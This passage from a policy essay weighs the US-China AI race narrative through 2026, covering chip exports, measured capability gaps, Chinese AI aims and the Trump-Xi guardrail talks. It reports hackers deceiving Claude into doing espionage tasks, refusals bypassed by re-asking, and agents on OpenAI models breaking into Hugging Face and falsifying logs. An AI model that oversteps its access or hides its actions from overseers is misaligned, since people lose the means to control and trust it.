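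The Trump administration then pursued part of the same goal without Congress. Its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, said the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance". It proposed to cut "red tape" and to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. It also called for testing advanced models for national-security risks and for research into how they work. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

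Abiri observes that people can use the race narrative this way without proving that a particular rule would slow companies down. The $100 million threshold in SB 1047 would have exempted almost every American developer. A serious argument from competition would have estimated how many weeks a safety plan would delay a company the size of Google and compared that delay with China's lag behind the United States, but the advertisements made no such comparison.

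### Selling chips to the rival

Huang and the supporters of export controls both wanted America to win, but they disagreed about whether to sell China chips. The dispute came to a head over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the tightened rules. It is less powerful for training models than Nvidia's best chips, but very useful for running models. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, after Huang lobbied the president in person.

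Huang argued that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to develop its own. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said on television that the aim was to sell the Chinese enough to get their developers "addicted" to American technology. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration wrote to Lutnick that the sale was "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's military and economic advantage in AI.

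Phenomenal World attributes the reversal to profit. When the administration asked for advice on its AI plan in March, no big technology company dared to suggest selling leading chips to China. By September, executives were promoting American exports as the way to win. Nvidia stood to earn billions, but the two sides also disagreed about how soon Chinese factories could make enough good chips, a question that evidence could help settle.

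If Chinese firms could replace Nvidia's chips within a year or two, a ban would mostly cost Nvidia sales. If they needed much longer, every H20 sold to China would add to what Chinese laboratories could do. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Huawei claimed that its best AI chip reached 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100, a model from 2020, but many of the chips came off the production line faulty. That evidence favoured the supporters of controls, at least for the next few years. The common image of China as a relentless rival supported neither side, because such a rival would both use American chips and try to replace them.

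Beijing's response did not fit either side's expectations well. Lutnick's remark about addiction offended Chinese officials because it reminded them of the opium that Britain had forced on China in the nineteenth century. They discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September the internet regulator told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought AGI would decide the balance of power, would have been less likely to refuse useful chips. The refusal is some evidence against an all-out Chinese race in 2025, though it may also have been a bargaining move or a way to create customers for Huawei. Liang, who had named the shortage of advanced chips as DeepSeek's main problem, might well have accepted them.

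## What is known of China's AI aims and abilities by late 2026

By late 2026 outsiders knew far more about what Chinese AI models could do than when DeepSeek released R1, because two governments and several research groups were testing new models. They had learned much less about what Chinese leaders wanted from AI. They were still largely guessing whether China would hold back if others did, based on how it regulated its own companies and how it had treated earlier promises.

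### How far behind the Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch looked for the last date on which that day's best open model might still have matched the best model in the world. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results and counted a match if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. That standard is generous to open models, and the gap grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher.

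The four-month figure compares open models with closed ones, so it is only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. It is relevant because the highest-scoring open models that spring were Chinese. When Epoch AI compared the countries directly, it found that every leading model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

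The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a slightly larger gap. It judged that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together from test results. V4 Pro scored 800 points, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, if V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

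In its technical paper, quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek put V4 about three to six months behind the leading models. A company has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is, so the true gap is unlikely to be much smaller.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison of hacking ability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It put two Chinese models, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), four to seven months behind the frontier. The open models AISI tested in 2025 had been six to ten months behind. The two Chinese models were four or five months behind on short hacking exercises but did worse in a simulated attack on a company network, which takes many steps. AISI warned readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities from these tests.

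Two later assessments are broadly similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to a model OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025. An October 2026 finding listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page covers the newer GLM-5.3, again only for hacking.

| Tester | What it compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, many tests | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
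| Epoch AI, from 2023 | Chinese and American models, many tests | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, four fields | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | 6–7 months |

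Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage, which is much less stable. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, reported a gap of around 3%, described as the lowest on record. Gilad Abiri, however, cited figures that put the gap at 2% in early 2025, so whether 3% is a record depends on whose figures are used. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores from another widely used index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, which is 28% lower. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, but the index's publisher had also changed its tests.

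A model can also seem closer or further behind depending on whether the gap is measured in months or points. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2 matched an American model released 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an earlier version of the same index when the best American model scored 60. If the leaders have just made a large jump, a rival can be close behind their previous model but still score well below their latest.

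### Why the estimates differ

Developers choose which results to publish. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old, but on CAISI's tests it was eight months behind. In PortBench, one of CAISI's tests, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. The test is secret, so no company can practise for it. V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public set of school mathematics problems, they scored 97% and 100%. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, also found that the gap on private tests was almost twice the gap on public ones.

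This pattern suggests, but does not prove, that Chinese developers tune their models to well-known tests. The mathematics problems are now so easy for leading models that they could hardly reveal a gap. V4 Pro also did badly on some hacking problems, scoring 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%, even though the problems came from a public website. SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, found that companies' own scores were on average five percentage points higher than independent scores on the same tests, with no significant difference between Chinese and American companies.

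Private tests can exaggerate the gap too. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy will score below the original. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. It also chose its tests before seeing the results. Some readers may still distrust its findings, because CAISI belongs to an agency that works to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". AISI's results are a useful check, although the two institutes work together.

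The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, reports that in Moonshot's published results its Kimi K3 model beat Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, on 12 of 35 tests. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3 in July 2026 on harder hacking tasks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes asking models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most serious result was running code of the model's own choosing, which the best American models achieved in 20 cases on average and K3 in none.

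Yet K3 also completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no defenders, and the best American models succeeded six or seven times in ten. Still, a model can be well behind the leaders and good enough to do harm, or to do useful work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody did commercially valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and K3 can handle many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic rich. Buyers of Chinese models may therefore feel that China has caught up, even if the lag in months has hardly changed.

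### Could hidden models make the gap smaller?

These measurements mostly cover models that companies have released. China may well have better models in private, as people who suspect it is closer than it looks sometimes argue, but American companies have private models too. Suppose the public gap is seven months and the best private American models are two months ahead of the public ones. If the best private Chinese models are also two months ahead, the true gap is still seven months. It is smaller only if China's private models are further ahead of its public ones than America's are. For China to be level, its private models would have to be nine months ahead of its public ones.

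The limited evidence suggests that the true gap is larger. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their strongest models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. That figure is one writer's estimate, but Epoch AI also warns that its own method may understate the gap for this reason.

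The claim that China has a secret AI model needs evidence beyond the failure to find one, as did the claim that the Soviets were hiding missiles. That evidence might be a large number of chips that no known company is using, or leading researchers who have stopped publishing. A secret laboratory would also need far more computing power than China's known AI companies seem able to spare.

### Chips, power and copying

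The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Huawei's chips are improving but still much weaker than Nvidia's. One Nvidia B300 chip does the work of three to five Huawei Ascend chips when running models, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Training models on Huawei's chips is harder than running them, because thousands of chips have to exchange data quickly. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei's system for linking chips has less than half the capacity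 of Nvidia's. Huawei's limited production is also a problem. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

Smugglers supply some of the rest. In 2025 CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips had reached China in 2024, with 140,000 as its best guess. The range is wide because smuggling is hard to track. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Smuggling on this scale weakens the controls and shows that some Chinese buyers need the chips badly enough to break American law to get them.

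Leopold Aschenbrenner had counted China's power plants among the reasons it could catch up. Zilan Qian replies in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China generates about twice as much power as the United States but lacks the chips to turn it into computing. She is equally doubtful that China has an advantage in AI talent. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. She thinks Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and raw resources for usable ones, and the early claims about China's data are an example.

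It is unclear why Chinese models are so close to American ones with so few chips. The Institute for Progress expects a 16-to-1 advantage in computing power to be worth a lead of about 13 months, based on how much extra computing power has improved models in the past. It attributes half of the difference, 6.5 months, to distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. ChinaTalk calls the evidence behind this estimate scarce.

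There is better evidence of large-scale copying. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models, 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September it described a campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Several Chinese laboratories deny that copying explains their progress. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these laboratories and supports tighter export controls, but it also holds the records of the exchanges.

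The competing explanation is efficiency. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories put more effort into saving computing power than American ones do, largely because they have to. He also listed distillation among their methods. ChinaTalk doubts that efficiency explains much, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and efficient methods soon spread to everyone.

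The next year or two should help settle this. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%. If copying had narrowed the gap by six months and the defences work, the gap should widen. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that the gap could reach nine months. But the US government had also just tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, so if the gap widens, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

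### What Beijing says about AGI

In August 2025 the State Council published the AI+ Initiative, its main plan for AI since 2017. It calls for using AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The target is for more than 70% of the relevant users to have adopted new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035 China is supposed to be an "intelligent" economy and society. The plan does not mention AGI.

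The Five-Year Plan that China's legislature approved in March 2026 builds on this approach. The Communist Party's guidance for the plan, issued in October 2025, told officials to carry out AI+ in full and to take the lead in applying AI to industry. Its list of future industries included quantum technology, nuclear fusion and "embodied" AI, which controls robots and other machines, but not AGI.

Chinese leaders are familiar with the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo told officials to pay attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to guard against its risks. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which is a fair description of an ordinary chatbot. Translating it as "AGI" can therefore make a routine instruction read like a declaration that China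 intends to build AGI. It is safer to judge China's aims by what officials were then told to fund.

In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked a conference whether every province really had to build up AI, computing power and electric vehicles. His question seems inconsistent with an all-out race, unless he wanted to stop the provinces from wasting chips that a central project could use.

Chinese companies are much more open about AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has called it his company's goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said AGI was certain to arrive and was only a step towards superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Talking about AGI attracts researchers and investors in Hangzhou as it does in San Francisco, but Alibaba's planned spending suggests that the company is serious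 about it.

The Chinese military wants AI as well. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found that many of the suppliers were private companies with no obvious state ties. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that researchers linked to the armed forces and the defence industry have published work on extracting the reasoning of leading American models, some of which covers how to avoid detection. A military would want to do this whether it hoped for AGI or only for better planning software.

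### Two readings of the same country

Chan, Matt Sheehan and Graham Webster, who has edited many of the English translations of Chinese AI policy, are among the specialists who think Beijing is mainly trying to put AI to use and become independent of foreign technology. Their reading fits the plans and where the money seems to go. But it relies heavily on public documents, which can't rule out a secret programme or a change of mind next year.

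Other analysts think that the state is already pursuing AGI and that Americans are looking for signs of it in the wrong place. *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), by William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of CSET, describes a state-backed effort to reach AGI by putting AI into factories, machines and city services, where it can learn from the physical world, instead of by training ever larger language models. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with government support, is also seeking an alternative to larger language models. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, proposed in 2023 that China treat AGI as it had treated the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and its first satellite.

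Zhu's proposal is evidence for both sides. It shows that an adviser with access to officials wanted a crash programme, but it also suggests that none existed, since he would hardly have needed to ask for one that did. The Wuhan argument is hard to test. If China is taking a different route to AGI, its lag in language models is a poor measure of its progress, so the best measurements available no longer count against the claim. Its supporters would need to say what the other route should have produced by a given date.

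Richards Heuer's method, comparing each fact with both explanations, shows how few of the facts separate them.

| Evidence | If Beijing mainly wants to use AI widely | If the state is racing to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Plans set targets for adoption and leave out AGI | Expected | Possible, if the goal is secret |
| Company heads announce AGI as their goal | Expected | Expected |
| The army buys AI and studies American models | Expected | Expected |
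| The government supports an institute for AGI | Possible | Expected |
| Scarce chips are spread among competing companies | Expected | Surprising |

The last row is the most informative, because a government cannot race seriously for AGI without chips, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide. If Beijing made companies pool their chips, stopped them from publishing their best models and put leading researchers into one closed project, Sheehan, Chan and Webster would have to change their minds. If, for several more years, chips went to whichever company could pay and the alternative routes received modest budgets and produced little, those who suspect a state effort would have to give up that suspicion or accept that it is untestable.

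Mirror-imaging can mislead both camps. An American who expects AGI within three years, and thinks it will decide who rules the world, may assume that any competent Chinese leader thinks the same and must therefore be racing in secret. Arthur Compton made a similar assumption about German scientists in 1942. But Chinese leaders may have read the same essays as American leaders and not believed them. An American who fears losing control of AI may assume too easily that Beijing shares the fear. Party leaders do talk about keeping AI controllable, but they may mean that the Party should control it.

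### China's rules and the strongest models

China had binding rules for chatbots before the United States had anything comparable at the national level. Measures requiring security reviews of chatbots took effect in August 2023, and since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content. In October 2025 China amended its Cybersecurity Law to include a general provision on monitoring AI risks.

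The 2023 measures restrict what ordinary Chinese users see much more than what laboratories build. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore train its most capable model and use it internally, for research or for the army, without being subject to the measures.

Advice to companies covers more risks. A framework that Chinese regulators endorsed in September 2025 discusses people losing control of AI and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a voluntary set of safety commitments. Zhipu had signed an international set in Seoul in May 2024, but it missed the February 2025 deadline to publish a plan for handling severe risks. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and American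 models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Chinese scientists are working on these risks, but much of the safety effort depends on companies choosing to act.

In Western tests, Chinese models refused some potentially harmful requests but not others. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but in ten tests it never refused to develop working attacks when the request did not sound malicious. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. DeepSeek's V4 Pro sometimes refused, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

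Even good safeguards on an open-weight model would give limited protection, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them. Beijing has so far allowed its companies to publish models that can help a hacker, while insisting that their public chatbots avoid forbidden political subjects. That looks more like different priorities than recklessness. American policy has a similar gap, since the White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed models but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

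### The espionage campaign and earlier promises

The strongest evidence for alarm is a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Two months earlier, the company had noticed hackers using its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes it as the first documented large-scale case of spying directed by AI, with Claude carrying out 80 to 90% of the operations. The hackers got into a few of the targets, though Claude sometimes slowed them down by reporting passwords that did not work.

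Anthropic published few technical details that others could check, and the Chinese government denied involvement. The report is still believable, because American officials had linked China to large hacking campaigns for years and Anthropic was admitting that outsiders had misused its product. It is good evidence that people working for the Chinese state will use powerful AI against foreign companies and governments, but weak evidence of a race to AGI, since a government with no interest in AGI would spy in the same way. The hackers' use of an American model also gives little reason to think they had a better Chinese one.

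The case matters most for the claim about restraint, because China had made a promise about hacking before. In September 2015 Xi agreed with President Obama that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies then saw fewer Chinese intrusions, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The promise never covered ordinary spying on governments, so only part of the 2025 campaign could have violated it.

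An agreement to limit AI would share a weakness with the 2015 agreement, because each side would find it hard to prove that the other was cheating. American and British testers can run any published Chinese model, and they now do so within weeks of release. But they cannot inspect a model that never leaves a Chinese laboratory, and Chinese officials cannot inspect unreleased American models either.

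## 2026: the rival in the dispute over slowing down

The claim that China would exploit American restraint had been hard to test because the United States had never offered any. In 2026 the head of a leading American AI company asked for a slower pace, the two governments opened talks about AI, and President Trump went from rejecting joint limits to announcing some. American officials often described what China wanted that year, but they rarely explained the basis for their claims.

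### Talks begin in May

That spring Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI rules at a Capitol Hill event with two Chinese scientists. According to Transformer, Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, responded that Chinese propaganda was "running a co-ordinated push to convince Americans to stop building data centers" and that American lawmakers were falling for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, also quoted by Transformer, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

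Kelly's answer came close to the inherent bad faith model, in which people read a rival's friendly act as a trick. Beijing may well run such campaigns. Investigators could look for one by tracing accounts and money, but finding one would not show that Sanders was wrong about the need for rules.

In mid-May, at a summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report, Bessent, who spoke for the American side, wanted a "protocol" that would above all keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an industrial scale, so the proposal did not obviously reflect a better opinion of China. A more likely reason is Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because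 hackers might exploit it. If so, new evidence about AI had changed American policy without changing the American view of China.

The two countries had one earlier agreement to build on. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little had followed. Sun Chenghao, who studies security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, expected the new talks to be broader and suggested keeping the dispute over chips out of them to improve the atmosphere.

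In July several former American officials defended the safety talks with an argument that a hawk could accept. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports their view that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. They have a point, because outsiders know little about Chinese intentions. But talks can also mislead. Soviet health officials talked freely to Matthew Meselson about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak and gave him a false account.

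### Amodei's essay and Trump's reply

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and that the industry coordinate its pace, and he called for global cooperation.

Amodei would be hard to accuse of trusting Beijing. In a 2024 essay, as Transformer summarises it, he recommended an "entente strategy" in which a group of allied countries would develop AI quickly while denying rivals the best chips. Authoritarian states could then become democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a superior military. That plan is compatible with a slower pace, because limits on China's chips would lengthen the lead that a slowdown would use up.

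Trump replied within two days that a smart president was enough to rein in AI. In a remark quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. He was right that it was leading, by some months on most measurements. But a lead is an odd reason to refuse to slow down, because it gives the leading country spare time that its rival lacks. His conclusion needs another premise, such as that the lead is too short to allow a slowdown or that China would soon overtake the United States, and being ahead is not evidence for either.

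American and Chinese officials were already discussing AI. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026), a Xinhua report carried by China Daily, called their exchanges during September's trade consultations candid, in-depth and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the same time.

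On 24 September, as he received Xi at the White House, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). That day Xi urged safeguards and said that AI should stay under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two statements may not quite conflict, since Xi could want safeguards in general without wanting a binding agreement with Washington. But someone who heard only Trump would have concluded that China opposed any change, when Xi was publicly asking for one.

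The White House announced the results on 25 September. It said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The governments would also set up a separate channel to warn each other of serious incidents. According to InfoCom's Greek report, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), they left open when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, and what each side would tell the other.

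Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought an obvious trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. This had become a realistic worry after nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise that summer and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, or Washington might have nothing to pass on.

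Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted the two countries could agree on much more. He said America was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which made cooperation difficult. His version of the race narrative is more careful than Trump's because it attributes to China only a belief that it can catch up, and the measured gap makes that belief reasonable.

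### From no guardrails to "joint guardrails"

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he hoped to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the countries. In effect he was treating China as a rival with which America could still make useful arrangements, a view compatible with few of the slogans about a race.

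A week later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips and tightened checks on chip exports to several countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, according to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report in Mint. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary and a defender of chip sales, was under pressure, as was Jensen Huang, who left Nvidia that month after confirming a relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. The scandal seems to have weakened the officials who favoured selling chips to China, though it had no bearing on their main argument, which was about how soon Chinese factories could replace American chips.

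Trump's position on guardrails changed over the same weeks. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes his speech at the Shenzhen summit. Frudd's Epoch Times report, *Bessent* (2026), covers what Trump told Fox News afterwards. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) covers his press conference on his return.

| When | Trump on limits to AI | Trump on China | Reported by |
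|---|---|---|---|
| By 14 September | A smart president is enough | America leads China and everyone else | Rendall and colleagues |
| 24 September | Leave AI "exactly where it is" | China wants that too | Political Wire |
| 18–19 November, summit speech | Against "any form of globalist regulation" | America is the world leader | VOA |
| 19 November, to Fox News | "Moderate regulations for safety purposes" | Xi wants them too | Frudd |
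| 20 November | "Joint guardrails" with Xi | China is second, and "whoever wins SI wins" | KJZZ and Frudd |

Trump's account of China's position changed along with his own, while Xi's public position barely moved. In September Trump said that China shared his wish to leave AI alone, and in November he said that it shared his wish for moderate rules. Xi was still calling for cooperation on safety on 19 November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Xinhua report that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

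KJZZ's report, from the American broadcaster NPR, suggests some domestic reasons for the change. Technology outages in the United States had become so bad that Trump replaced the White House's cyber director, and voters in both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they disliked unlimited building of data centres. The timing does not prove that either influenced him, but no discovery about China's intentions preceded the change, and he continued to describe a race that somebody would win.

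The guardrails remained undefined. Trump told NBC that minimal safety mechanisms would be a good thing, but when asked what they would involve, he said he and Xi had not gone into definitions (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, citing Reuters).

Bessent was more specific about military AI. He told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and not to let AI take major military actions by itself. Neither government put this in a written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither explained which actions count as major or how anyone would check. A state that meant to cheat could make such a promise as easily as one that meant to keep it, so the promise is weak evidence of either country's restraint. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic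 Council, who supports the idea, told VOA that the Chinese military hopes AI will let it decide faster than its enemies. He also warned that commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations, even where a human officially decides.

In the same interview Bessent said America still had to stay ahead because "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models", and American laboratories were the best defence. His claim about the attacks was wrong. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the Chinese state-sponsored hackers whom Anthropic exposed in 2025 had used Claude. He could have made a sounder argument from the tests showing that Chinese open models will help with hacking and that anyone can strip out their safeguards. Instead he blamed China for the whole danger, including the part that came from American companies.

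### Does money explain the race narrative?

Critics of the race narrative often explain it by pointing to who benefits. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-author of the 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, makes this argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, think some of these people believe the story and others may be exaggerating on purpose. They compare the technology industry to the groups in Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* that had privileged information about foreign threats and stood to gain from alarm.

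In a second paper, *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace what technology companies have asked for while invoking China. Lu's article for Transformer draws on the paper and gives many examples.

| Who | What they said | What they wanted or gained |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Either "we own AI" or China and Russia do | Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion |
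| Andreessen Horowitz | California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
| OpenAI, advice on the 2025 AI Action Plan | Mentioned China more than 30 times, in every proposal | Data centres, government customers, looser copyright rules |
| Nvidia | America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" | Freedom to export chips |
| Anthropic | China "could surpass us economically and militarily" | Tighter limits on chips for China |
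| Leopold Aschenbrenner | "The free world's very survival is at stake" | Later started a fund, now over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres |

Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Lu it was an open secret in Washington that people could get anything done by attaching the word China to it. Leading the Future, a political fund started by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, has since raised over $100 million to support election candidates who favour the AI industry and to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

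A company that profits from saying China is racing would probably say so whether or not it was true, so its statement is hardly evidence either way.

The best sign that the race story is partly a tool is how easily officials have kept it while changing what winning means. Under Biden the goal was to reach AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, his colleague, then defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

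But interests do not fully explain why the narrative about China persists. Nvidia and Anthropic both used it to ask for opposite policies, so it cannot simply be the product of one industry's demands. The Biden administration's chip controls cost American companies sales, and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed strengthening them. Axios reporters found that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China, which suggests the officials believed what they said.

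Some of the loudest believers have also said things that do not help them sell AI. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". On 22 November 2026, by then Meta's chief AI officer, he published an essay saying it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. VOA reports that he called on researchers to leave the "default path". The two views are consistent, and the second is at least some evidence that he means what he says.

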